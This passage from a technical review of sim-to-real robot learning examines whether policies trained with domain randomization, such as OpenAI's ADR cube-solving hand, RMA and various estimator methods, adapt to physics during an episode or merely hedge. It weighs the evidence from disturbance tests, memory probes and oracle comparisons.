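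The second problem is that ADR tests one edge at a time. A policy may cope with a slippery cube or a delayed camera alone but fail when both occur together. Such combinations can be rare enough for the average score to stay above the threshold, so the ranges keep widening. The outcome can also depend on which ranges widen first. To reduce this problem, Handa and colleagues ran a separate copy of ADR on each of their eight processors, so different copies could reach different extremes.

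Later projects often kept the name but simplified the method. In *DextrAH-RGB*, Singh, Allshire and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm and hand to grasp objects, and chose the final randomization ranges manually. Whenever the policy did well enough, all the ranges widened together towards those limits. This loses ADR's ability to discover how much variation a policy can handle, but keeps the benefit of starting with an easy task.

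Singh and colleagues also used the schedule to fade out the velocity readings, so the policy had to rely on memory to work out how fast things were moving. A policy trained this way would do worse without memory even if it had learned nothing about friction or mass.

Several projects from 2026 use similar schedules. *LUCID* (2026) widens all of its adaptive ranges according to the average difficulty level that the simulated robots have reached. *AnyViewDex* (2026) adopts the DextrAH-RGB training method, with 50 difficulty levels. In *ADEPT* (2026), some of the settings labelled ADR are not random. Gravity rises from zero to its normal value over 50 steps, while the goals become more exacting. Every episode at a given step has the same gravity, so the policy does not need to infer it.

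*DexFormer* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's original idea. It combines ADR with a transformer that receives a history of observations. In simulation, this policy learned faster and succeeded more often than recurrent policies. A version of it then grasped objects with a real LEAP hand and with three variants of the hand that had parts of some fingers removed. ADR widened the ranges of observation noise and gravity, so the history could have helped by filtering noise as well as by identifying the hand.

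*EigenDEXplore* reuses DeXtreme's task and ADR to test a different way of exploring hand movements. In simulation, with the same randomization for all methods, its policies averaged 12.3 consecutive successes, compared with 8.8 for ordinary control of each joint. They also moved through ADR's levels earlier. How far ADR widens its ranges therefore depends partly on how easily a policy learns the basic task, so a wider range alone doesn't show that the policy adapts.

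Other robot hands have manipulated cubes without ADR. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) trained cube-turning policies with fixed, manually chosen ranges for properties such as fingertip friction, and single values for the cube's mass and friction. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to turn the layers of a Rubik's cube using 435 turns that people had performed by remote control, instead of randomized simulation. It succeeded in 99% of 300 attempts to turn a layer with a real hand. Their complete system solved all ten scrambled cubes it tried, in an average of about 137 seconds. The task was easier than OpenAI's because the cube had only two layers in each direction and the robot could put it down on a table to change its grip.

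## Tests of whether the cube policy learns during an episode

Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the cube policy partway through simulated trials and measured its recovery times and failure rates. They also trained probes to read physical settings from its memory. The recovery times are good evidence that the policy learns during an episode, but the failure rates and probe results are weaker evidence than they seem.

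Akkaya and colleagues used "meta-learning" here to mean that the policy updates its belief about how the world responds to its actions as evidence comes in, not that it can learn new tasks.

### Disturbing the policy partway through

In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times, without turning any faces. After the 10th flip, and again after the 30th, the researchers made one of three changes:

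- They wiped the network's memory and left the hand, the cube and the physics as they were.
- They redrew all the randomized physical settings and left the memory and the position of the cube as they were.
- They disabled one joint of the hand, chosen at random.

They also ran trials with no changes, and trials in which one joint didn't work from the start.

If the policy learns during a trial, its first flips should be slower than later ones. It should slow down after each change in conditions, then speed up again as it learns about the new ones. Akkaya and colleagues also expected more failures at the start of a trial and just after each change.

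The times matched these predictions. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average. Over the next few flips, the time fell to around 4 seconds and stayed there. It rose sharply after a memory wipe or a change of physics, then came down again. The same tests with face turns instead of flips gave similar results.

The memory wipe is the most informative of the three changes because it leaves everything outside the network the same. A policy that did not use its memory would continue at the same speed.

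### How much of the speed-up is learning

Wiping the memory slowed the policy much less than starting a new trial did. Akkaya and colleagues explain that each trial began with the cube in a random position, whereas by the 10th flip the hand had a good hold on it. Part of the early speed-up of 1.6 seconds therefore comes from a better grip, which a policy without memory could also gain. The slowdown after a wipe is a better measure of how much the memory helps.

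The policy may use that memory to estimate the cube's speed as well as the physics. It could rebuild the speed estimate in two or three steps, or about a quarter of a second, so losing it should cause only a short delay.

The memory also reflects what the hand is doing. Akkaya and colleagues recorded all 1,024 units of the network's memory over two minutes of handling and sorted them by when they were active. They found four groups, each tied to a particular movement, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm. According to OpenAI, the most active group shows whether the hand is about to flip the cube or turn its top face. Wiping the memory erases this information as well, but the researchers wiped it just after a completed flip, when there was probably little movement to interrupt.

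Changing the physics helps to rule out these other explanations because it leaves the memory intact. The memory still holds information about how fast the cube is moving and what the policy was doing, but anything it has stored about the physics is now wrong. However, if the cube suddenly becomes larger or more slippery, a grip that worked before may fail, which could slow down any policy. Wiping the memory doesn't disturb the grip in this way. The policy slowed down in both tests, and the simplest explanation is that its memory held useful information about the physics.

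A useful further test would have been to change the physics and wipe the policy's memory at the same moment. If outdated information was part of the problem, the policy should recover faster when its memory is wiped than when it is kept.

### Why only completed trials count in the timing

If hard trials end early, a policy can appear to speed up without learning anything. Suppose half the simulated worlds are easy, and each flip in them takes 4 seconds and never fails. In the other half, each flip takes 8 seconds and has a 20% chance of ending the trial. After ten flips, only 11% of the hard trials would still be running, so the average time per flip would have fallen from about 6 seconds to a little over 4.

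Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem by timing only the trials that reached all 50 flips. Every average then covers the same trials, so a fall in the average must come from faster flips. However, the times describe only worlds in which the policy did well enough to finish.

The same correction isn't possible for failure rates, because a trial that reaches 50 flips has no failures. In the example, the failure rate falls from 10% on the first flip to about 2% on the eleventh only because most of the hard trials have ended. Changing the physics brings in new hard worlds, so the rate returns to 10% and then falls again, while wiping the policy's memory leaves it at 2%.

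The actual failure rates were high at the start, stayed close to zero after a memory wipe, and jumped after a change of physics. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy failed after a change of physics because it was still acting as if the old physics applied. They attribute the low rate after a wipe to the hand's good hold on the cube. Both explanations are plausible, but a policy that never learned during an episode would produce the same pattern, so the failure rates aren't evidence of adaptation.

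### A broken joint

When one joint was disabled from the start, the policy gradually got faster over all 50 flips, which took more than three minutes at 4 seconds or more per flip. A better grip is unlikely to explain this, because with an intact hand the early gains ended within a few flips. Training had varied the joints' range and strength, but the published list of variations doesn't include a disabled joint. The policy therefore seems to have adjusted to a fault it had never encountered in that form, though it never became as fast or reliable as it was with an intact hand.

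When the joint broke partway through, failures jumped and then became less common, but the policy never quite performed as well as it did when the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have "locked in" some information and become less able to change, or that it may have had fewer flips to learn about the fault.

The first explanation fits the way the policy was trained. Most physical settings stayed fixed within each training episode, so training gave the policy no evidence that they could change. An ideal learner that was certain these settings were fixed would become increasingly confident in its early conclusions and need more evidence to overturn them. By this reasoning, the policy recovers from a change of physics better than its training required.

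The comparison is also slightly biased against the policy. A trial counted in the timing only if the policy completed 50 flips. When a joint broke after the 10th flip, the policy had to complete only 40 without it, so these timings may include some worse faults than those from trials with a joint broken from the start. The second change disabled another random joint after the 30th flip. If the first joint stayed disabled, the hand may then have had two broken joints, compared with one in the trials with a joint broken from the start.

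### What the comparisons leave out

Akkaya and colleagues didn't run these tests on a policy without memory. Wiping the memory of such a policy would do nothing, but the other tests would have shown how much of the early speed-up comes from a better grip, and how much a sudden change of physics slows down a policy that has learned nothing about the old physics.

The closest comparison comes from 2018, when Andrychowicz and colleagues found that block-turning policies without memory reached fewer targets than those with it. They didn't measure whether later turns were faster than earlier ones, so their result doesn't show whether the policies learned during an episode.

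The disturbance tests also included only policies trained with ADR. They show that these policies adapt, but not that widening the ranges caused them to adapt, because recurrent policies trained with fixed ranges might have recovered in the same way.

### Reading the memory

For the second kind of test, Akkaya and colleagues trained probes on the network's memory. Each probe was a small network that predicted whether one physical setting was above or below its average. The four settings were the cube's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the time between actions. The researchers recorded the memory after 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds, and tested the probes in simulated worlds they hadn't used for training.

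At the first step, before the hand had done anything, the probes did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Within seconds, they distinguished larger cubes from smaller ones with more than 80% accuracy. Their accuracy for mass was only 50% to 60%.

Even the small margin for mass may mean nothing. The cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and the dividing line was 90 grams. If the researchers drew masses uniformly from that range, as they describe, about 56% of the cubes were above the line, so a probe that always answered "heavier" would be right about 56% of the time.

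The policy doesn't seem to have kept a precise record of the cube's weight either, even though the force on the fingers depends on weight. Weight is determined by mass and gravity, both of which varied. If the memory had held the exact weight, and both settings were drawn evenly from their ranges, a probe's output for the question about mass could still have been correct more than 80% of the time.

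The result for cube size has a different weakness. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube at every step, and when the fingers are holding the cube, the distances between them give a good idea of its size. A probe could therefore recover the size from the network's latest observation, even if the network had never estimated it. Akkaya and colleagues could have checked this by training a probe on the current observation alone, but they report no such comparison. Learning would explain the rise in accuracy over the first seconds, but so would the fingers taking a moment to close around the cube.

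### How precise is the estimate?

A more detailed probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and gave a probability for each. Akkaya and colleagues measured its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{8}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of bin $i$. If all eight bins are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Halving the number of equally likely bins reduces the entropy by 1 bit.

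The entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in the first 5 seconds and then levelled off at about 2 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely bins. Four bins cover 8 or 9 mm of the roughly 17 mm range of sizes, which makes this a rough estimate for a cube less than 7 cm wide.

Akkaya and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that the policy stores only the information it needs to act optimally. That fits the theory, since an agent has no reason to estimate a setting more precisely than its actions require. But the levelling off could also have occurred because the policy could not sense the size any better, or because training did not reach the best policy.

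The limit could also come from the probe, which the researchers trained on memories recorded at 4.8 seconds but used throughout the trial. If the network stored size differently later, the probe might have missed further improvements. Entropy also measures only the probe's confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

### Wider ranges and more readable memory

Akkaya and colleagues expected policies trained in more varied simulations to store more information about the current simulation. To test this on four block-turning policies, they used probes to predict, after 4.8 seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Accuracy rose with ADR entropy, which measures the width of the training ranges. It was 68% for the small ADR policy, 75% for the medium, 79% for the large and 83% for the XL.

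The difference between 68% and 83% is much too large to be chance. Its cause is less clear, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Longer training makes a policy handle the block better and hold it more steadily, which could make the block's size easier to determine.

The probe results also depend on the ranges used for testing. If the researchers tested each policy on its own training range, the question was easier for policies with wide ranges, because a typical block was further from the average. If they tested all four on the same wide range, the policy with the small range had to handle blocks unlike any it had trained on.

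The 2018 result is a reason to doubt that wide ranges are necessary. Andrychowicz and colleagues' 80% accuracy came from a policy trained on blocks that varied in size by only 5% either way, yet that policy did about as well as the large ADR policy. Block sizes in the 2019 probe tests varied by about 16% either way, which should have made the question easier. The two projects used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

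In a control experiment on the walking robot Cassie, Siekmann and colleagues found that randomization made most settings no easier to read. This also suggests that a setting can be readable simply because it affects what the robot observes.

### Adapting to size but perhaps not to mass

The tests suggest that the cube policy adapts to some settings but not others. Cube size changes where the fingers have to go, and the hand can sense the size at every touch. Mass matters less when the hand moves the cube slowly, and the policy can also learn less about mass from slow movements.

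The block-turning policy supports this reading, since its memory held more information about mass than the cube policy's. Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because it turned the block by tossing it, which required pushing with the right force. The cube policy moved more carefully, to avoid accidentally turning the faces out of line.

However, tossing a block also reveals more about its mass. The block policy may have stored more information about mass because the task required it, or because that information was hard to avoid. Separating these explanations would require a task in which mass is easy to sense but doesn't affect the best movement.

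The probes also do not show whether the cube policy was hedging against differences in mass or could ignore them without performing worse. To find out, one would have to give a policy the true mass and see whether it performed better.

### Disturbances on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand while it handled the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several flips and face turns in each case, though OpenAI says it performed below its peak.

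The researchers ran these as demonstrations and didn't count successes or measure times. The demonstrations show that the system tolerates disturbances, which either a hedging or an adaptive policy could do. A grip firm enough for any cube might also work with a glove on. A hand that was slow just after the glove went on and faster a minute later would be evidence of adaptation.

When the hand turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back before trying again. This could be simple feedback that needs no memory, because the policy receives the face angles at every step. When the hand was stuck, it often changed its grip and tried again. This is more suggestive of memory, because the memoryless policies of 2018 tended to stay stuck.

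Akkaya and colleagues also noticed that the hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after struggling with one face for a while. They suggest that the policy hadn't yet learned how the cube behaved early in the trial, and had partly forgotten it by the end of a long struggle. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the early failures, saying that the network has to solve the cube and adapt to the physical world at the same time.

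Early failures are clearest in the ten trials with vision alone. Five ended after three or four moves, and the other five lasted at least 17. The policy may have been more likely to fail until it had adapted, or some trials may have begun with a bad grip or a wrong estimate of the cube's position. With sensors in the cube, the same policy lasted at least 13 moves in nine out of ten trials, so errors in vision probably account for some of the early failures.

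### Later probes of robot policies

More recent probes have found similar information in the memories of networks that fly quadrotors. For *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one small recurrent network to imitate them all. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. A linear probe could estimate a quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory, and the estimates became more accurate during the flight.

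Nobody had trained the network to report this ratio, so the information emerged much as it did in the cube policy. But imitation pushes a network more directly to identify its craft than ordinary domain randomization does. A cautious action that is tolerable for every craft may still earn a good reward under domain randomization, but imitation training penalizes it because it is a poor match for what most of the specialists would do.

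The choice of ratio also matters. Eschmann and colleagues point out that a policy needs to infer only the combinations of settings that affect how the craft responds. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) make the same point in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* about a policy that summarizes its recent history in eight numbers. They argue that the summary identifies a group of equivalent craft rather than one exact set of values, because a heavy quadrotor with strong motors can fly just like a light one with weaker motors. They trained a second network to turn each summary into a range of possible quadrotors, each described by 19 physical settings.

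This is another reason to be careful with the result for cube mass. A probe that can't predict the mass might still predict some combination of mass, friction and motor strength that matters more for controlling the hand.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the decoded settings could explain the policy's actions. They put the settings into a standard quadrotor controller, gave the controller the same recorded flight data as the policy, and found that it produced similar motor commands. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it connects the stored information to what the policy does. But the policy had learned its summary with the help of the true physical settings, and part of its training rewarded summaries from which those settings could be recovered. The result therefore doesn't show that a policy would learn the same information from randomization alone.

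*SleepWalking* (2026) studies a legged robot that walks without cameras. It examines which facts about the physics and terrain can be recovered from the robot's history, and how the network's internal summary changes when a foot first hits the front of a step. Here too, training used privileged information to shape the summary, so the summary was designed to be readable.

### Does changing the estimate change the action?

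Even a perfect probe can't show that a policy uses the information the probe finds. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) makes this point about robot models that follow written instructions. The researchers found concepts such as "fast" and "careful" inside the models, then changed the matching parts of the network to see whether the robot's behaviour changed.

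A similar test of the cube policy would start with a small cube in the hand. Researchers would change only the policy's memory, so that a probe would classify the cube as large. If the policy used its size estimate, the fingers should open too wide, then adjust as new evidence came in. If the behavior didn't change, the probe had found information that the policy didn't use. Akkaya and colleagues didn't try this. Mikulik and colleagues ran a related test in 2020, translating memory states between trained networks and ideal learners, but they used simple prediction and gambling tasks.

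Other researchers have since edited the internal states of robot policies, though not to change an estimate of the physics. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) changed a trained policy's internal activity to help a group of quadrotors avoid collisions. The edits had to preserve activity related to each robot's own dynamics, because otherwise the policy commanded movements that the robot couldn't make. This suggests that such activity influences the actions, but the method was designed to leave it unchanged. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) edited activations to control the speed and formation of a group of quadrotors without retraining their policy.

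Some edits to models that predict motion do target physics. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) describes a model of a robot arm that infers a summary of the current conditions, which follows the mass of the load as it changes. The researchers tested what happens when they swap in a different summary while the arm carries 3 kilograms. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this kind of edit. After a single change to the model's memory, its next 12 predictions must match what a simulator shows would have happened, and features that the edit wasn't meant to affect must stay the same. Neither model chooses actions, so editing it doesn't show how a policy would respond.

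*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest link between an estimate and an action. Its system, SCOUT, stores its estimate of an object's hidden physics in a separate set of numbers. One network uses this estimate to predict the result of an action, and another uses it to choose the next action. After each attempt, SCOUT compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the estimate to reduce the error, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. If a bar tips to the left when the robot lifts it, the estimate of the bar's balance point changes, and the robot can grip it in a different place.

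Li and colleagues tested SCOUT on five simulated tasks that needed trial and error, such as sliding a brick with unknown friction. They compared it with a version that couldn't adapt and one that received a record of its earlier attempts. The record reduced the number of attempts needed on every task, and SCOUT needed the fewest. They also transferred SCOUT's beliefs between doors that had the same physics but different shapes, and they could read the hidden physical setting from the beliefs.

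In SCOUT, changing the estimate changes the action. This effect is partly built into the design, because the estimate is the only part of the system that changes between attempts. An ordinary recurrent policy keeps its physical estimates in the same memory as its current movement and recent observations, so an edit meant to change one could easily disturb the others.

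## Comparisons with policies that are told the physics

Researchers can measure how much a policy benefits from information about the physics by training policies with different amounts of it and comparing their returns. A probe can show only that a policy's memory contains such information, for example the friction or the mass. A policy without any information about the physics sometimes earns much less reward than one that is given it, and sometimes almost as much. A good estimator of the physics can recover most of the difference.

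### How the comparison works

The full design compares three policies trained in the same randomized simulator: an oracle policy, a memoryless policy and an estimator policy, which receives a guess about the physics worked out from its recent observations and actions. The difference in return between the oracle and the memoryless policy is the cost of not knowing the physics, and it has two parts:

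$$R_{\text{oracle}}-R_{\text{memoryless}}=\left(R_{\text{oracle}}-R_{\text{estimator}}\right)+\left(R_{\text{estimator}}-R_{\text{memoryless}}\right)$$

The memoryless policy's shortfall relative to the estimator policy is avoidable loss, because the estimator policy gets its higher return without privileged information. In the invented pushing task, always pushing with medium force scores 4 points less than the oracle, and learning from the first push recovers 3.5 of those points. If a wrong push ends the episode and no safe action reveals the surface, none of the 4-point loss is avoidable.

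An estimator gives only a lower bound on the avoidable part of the shortfall, since a better estimator might recover more. Poor training can also distort the comparison, because if the memoryless policy never learned the task properly, its shortfall reflects that failure as well as hedging.

### Predicting the parameters during the task

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, built the estimator as a separate network. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "universal policy" that received the true physics parameters as extra inputs. They then trained a second network, which they called online system identification, to predict those parameters from the last three time steps of states and actions. At test time, the policy received these predictions instead of the true values.

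The first version worked badly. Its training data came from a policy that always had the right parameters, so the data included none of the odd movements that follow a wrong prediction. One error led to unfamiliar movements and then to more errors. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the predictor's own estimates and trained the predictor to output the true parameters in those episodes too. After three to five rounds, the combined system did almost as well as the universal policy with the true values.

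They used four simulated tasks, including throwing a block of unknown mass to a set height and hopping on a surface of unknown friction. They tried an ordinary randomized policy on only one task, balancing two linked poles on a moving cart. The lower pole's centre of mass could be up to 0.6 metres to either side of its middle, a range they chose so that different worlds would need different strategies. The randomized policy did worse than the one given the true values. They plotted the results as curves without giving averages, so the size of the avoidable loss isn't clear.

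A test with the hopping robot shows that the estimates affected its behaviour. The robot crossed a track with a friction of 0.9 everywhere except for a 10-metre stretch. The universal policy had the same weights in every run, and only its friction input changed. It did about as well with the predicted friction as with the true friction, and worse when the input stayed at 0.9.

An oracle isn't always an upper limit on performance. When the pole in a swing-up task was longer and its load heavier than any in training, the policy with predicted parameters clearly beat the one with true parameters. The universal policy had never trained with those true values as inputs. Yu and colleagues suggest that the predictor worked by switching between strategies the policy already had.

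### Searching for a strategy on the target

A year later, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, kept the universal policy but dropped the predictor. They used the parameter inputs to select a strategy. For instance, a low friction setting might produce a cautious walk and a high one an aggressive run. In the target world, an evolutionary search tried different settings and kept those that earned the highest return. The best settings didn't have to match the true physics, which helps when the target differs from the simulator in ways the parameters can't describe.

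All the tests took place in simulation. To imitate the reality gap, the target environments had a different physics engine, added delay, a more realistic motor model or a soft foot. The baselines were a memoryless randomized policy, a policy that received the last 10 observations, and online system identification. Each baseline could train further in the target environment, using as much experience there as the search did.

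On a one-legged hopper, the search succeeded when at least five parameters had varied in training, and all three alternatives failed. On a two-legged walker, the memoryless policy did about as well as the search, and online system identification did worse. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, online system identification matched the search, and the memoryless policy did worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that one running gait suits many versions of the walker, but the best movements for the hopper and HalfCheetah depend more on the physics, so a single strategy is too cautious or fails.

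The policy with 10 observations didn't transfer successfully in any task. Yu and colleagues think this was partly because a policy with more inputs is harder to train. Poor results from a policy with memory therefore don't show that there was nothing useful to learn.

Strategy optimization uses the target's reward signal to search for a single strategy over many attempts, often 30,000 time steps in these tests. The chosen strategy then stays the same throughout an episode. For both reasons, strategy optimization isn't in-context adaptation as defined here, but it shows how much a strategy chosen for one world can gain over one chosen for all of them.

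### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a controller for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, has two stages:

1. An encoder network compresses 17 facts about the simulated world into a code of eight numbers. The facts are the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. A walking policy receives the code along with the robot's current state and last action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. They act as the teacher.
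2. A student network learns to predict the code from the last half-second of states and actions. It trains on walks in which the policy used the student's own predictions.

On the robot, the student updates the code 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. The code needs to preserve only what matters for walking, so the student doesn't have to distinguish between parameters that have the same effect on the robot's movement.

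Kumar and colleagues compared the policies in simulation, using three training runs of each and 1,000 episodes per run:

| Policy | Success | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, given the true code | 76.2% | 1.35 m | 5.23 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m | 5.22 |
| Randomized, without the code | 62.4% | 1.13 m | 4.62 |
| Predicts all the parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m | 4.82 |
| RMA with the student switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m | 4.72 |

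The randomized policy's success rate was 13.8 points below the oracle's, and RMA recovered 11.1 of those points, or about 80%. It recovered more than 90% of the shortfall in distance and reward. Most of the performance loss from not knowing the physics was therefore avoidable in this task. The test was demanding, because the physics changed about once a second on average and the ranges were slightly wider than in training.

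The design makes it less likely that memory helped mainly by smoothing noise or compensating for delays, because the history can affect the robot's actions only through eight numbers trained to describe the simulated world. But those numbers also encode the height of the ground, which changes as the robot walks, so part of the benefit may come from sensing the terrain.

Predicting all 17 facts directly gave a lower success rate than making no prediction. If Kumar and colleagues had tried only that estimator, the robot's falls would have looked like an unavoidable result of not knowing the physics.

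"RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" compares RMA on a real A1 with the manufacturer's controller and with a version of RMA whose student is switched off. It doesn't test the randomized policy on the robot, to avoid damaging it. With the student off, the robot stopped making progress at payloads above 8 kg, though it rarely fell. With the student on, it could carry 12 kg. But RMA without its student is a poor stand-in for the randomized policy, because it relies on a code and doesn't get the right one. In simulation, its success rate was 10 points lower than the randomized policy's. The real-robot trials therefore show that RMA's policy needs its student, but they don't show that RMA beats hedging on a real robot.

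A test on a slippery surface gave more direct evidence of adaptation. The researchers covered the robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily plastic sheet, which it managed in 90% of runs. In one run, two of the code's numbers changed when the robot began to slip. They stayed changed while the robot was on the oil, even after it had recovered roughly its normal rhythm, so the student was still passing information about the new conditions to the policy.

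### Newer tests of explicit estimates

In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system that already has memory benefits from an explicit estimate of the hidden parameters. They started with DreamerV2, which learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains a policy on episodes generated by that model. They added a network that estimates the hidden parameters and passed its estimates to the model and the policy. Mean return over five simulated tasks rose from 473 to 669.

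More than half of this gain came from two tasks in which the hidden parameter also determines the goal. In one, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. PrivilegedDreamer scored 555 and DreamerV2 168. Caution doesn't help in such a task, because no single place is right for both kinds of object. When only the friction under a running robot varied, the scores were much closer, 766 and 716.

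In another version, Byrd and colleagues trained DreamerV2's memory to predict the hidden parameter but didn't give the prediction to the policy. The mean return was 442, no better than ordinary DreamerV2's. This version's predictions were also less accurate than the full system's, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of withholding them. Still, a policy may not use information that a probe can read from its memory.

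RMA scored only 369 in the same tests, but this is weak evidence about the method. It was trained for 2 million steps, compared with 1.2 billion for the walking policy in 2021, and Byrd and colleagues suspect that this was too few. They don't report scores for an oracle, so we don't know how much of the loss was avoidable.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the full three-way comparison. Its simpler task was to swing up a simulated pendulum, with gravity, length and mass varied from 0.1 to 2 times their normal values. The table shows average returns over 10 training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The estimator is a transformer trained to predict the true parameters from 20 observed transitions.

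| What varied | Oracle | Memoryless | Estimator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | −148 | −175 | −163 | 44% |
| Gravity | −280 | −355 | −305 | 67% |
| Length | −160 | −348 | −212 | 72% |
| All three | −384 | −575 | −420 | 81% |

Knowing the length improved the return about seven times as much as knowing the mass did, although both varied by the same proportion. The width of a parameter's range is therefore a poor guide to how much return a policy loses by hedging against it. When all three parameters varied, another transformer matched the oracle with a return of −382. This transformer was trained to improve the policy's return instead of predicting the parameters.

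The same study included a real robot arm that pushed a box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's mass and two kinds of friction varied in one version of the task, and its centre of mass also varied in the harder version. Iannotta and colleagues trained three policies of each kind and gave each policy 60 real trials per version. The real-robot tests had no oracle because nobody could supply the true friction.

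| Policy | Mass and friction, simulated | Mass and friction, real | Centre of mass too, simulated | Centre of mass too, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97% | | 95% | |
| Memoryless | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimator trained to predict the parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained to improve the policy's return | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

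When only mass and friction varied, the oracle and the memoryless policy had almost the same average return in simulation, −286 and −287. The memoryless policy could observe the box and correct its pushes, so being given the physics added very little. All three estimator policies scored slightly better than the oracle, although they had no more information about the physics. The best estimator policy's 9-point lead over the memoryless policy on the real robot may therefore have little to do with identifying mass and friction. It may have come from differences in training or from effects that the simulator left out.

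An unknown centre of mass hurt performance much more, since a push through the middle of a lopsided box turns it. The memoryless policy's success rate in simulation was 27 points below the oracle's. The estimator trained to predict the next state recovered 10 of those points and also did best on the real robot. The other two estimators recovered none on average. One of the three runs that trained the estimator to improve the policy's return failed even in simulation, but the best of the three had the highest success rate of any run on the real robot, 63%.

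The study's abstract says that policies with estimates beat the memoryless baseline in every setting, but these averages contradict that. A safer conclusion is that estimates can help a real robot when the hidden property changes which movements work and training produces a good estimator. Iannotta and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with recurrent policies, such as the one Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck.

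Their study is unusual in comparing these policies under matched conditions. In their November 2026 review, He and Xu conclude that randomization makes policies robust but risks making them conservative, while adaptation during deployment uses the robot's history to infer the remaining mismatch. They note that many systems combine the two, and that separating their contributions still requires matched comparisons. They also graded one central claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers. Of these claims, 145 had a comparison that isolated what was being transferred, but only 15 of those also had a measure of how much the results varied. They found no independent replications that met their definition.

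### Does randomization make policies too cautious?

Robotics papers often say that randomization makes policies overly conservative. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the Laikago, a four-legged robot. A policy trained with randomized dynamics could trot at up to 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 for one trained without randomization. The difference was the same in simulation and on the real robot.

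The randomization included delays of up to 20 milliseconds, although the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. For a pacing gait without velocity readings, randomization raised the longest delay the policies tolerated from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but reduced the strongest sideways push they withstood from 22 to 13 newtons. A controller trained with long delays may have to make gentler corrections, which would make it less able to resist a push. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause transfer to fail.

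None of the policies in the experiment had memory. The experiment therefore measures how much hedging slows a policy, but it can't show whether a policy that could learn the delay would have kept its full speed.

Other measurements don't show a steady loss of performance as ranges widen. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The average error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with the reference ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. The reference ranges had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted them for this robot. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four widths on simulated tasks with three learning algorithms. Narrow randomization often improved transfer,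 and widening it sometimes undid the gain.

Policies trained with randomization can even be faster than those trained without it. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization averaged 2.41 metres per second on one level of a simulated course, while two policies trained with it averaged 2.58 and 2.74. Policies trained without randomization also failed on the real bicycle, which vibrated strongly and immediately fell over.

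Lower reward isn't always a sign of caution. *GzDRL* (2026) says a policy for balancing a pendulum on a quadrotor learned "more conservatively" with 10% randomization because it earned 398 in training, while a policy trained without randomization earned 428. But returns varied by more than 130 within each group, and the randomized policy had to learn from a mixture of simulated worlds. In later tests that varied the dynamics for both policies, the randomized one earned 643 and the other 440.

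RMA's results raise the same problem. Kumar and colleagues call their randomized baseline very conservative, but it used more torque than the oracle and moved less smoothly. A cautious walker should give up speed to stay on its feet, but this one was slower than the oracle and also fell sooner. It may have just learned to walk less well. Training an oracle on the same ranges is one way to separate these explanations. If widening the ranges slows the oracle too, either training has become harder or the added environments are harder to walk in. If it slows only the memoryless policy, the cause is that the policy doesn't know the physics.

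*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also warns against combining parameter values that couldn't occur together, because the policy may learn to ignore differences that matter.

### Asking for caution

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average return, so any caution is a side effect. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, built caution into the objective:

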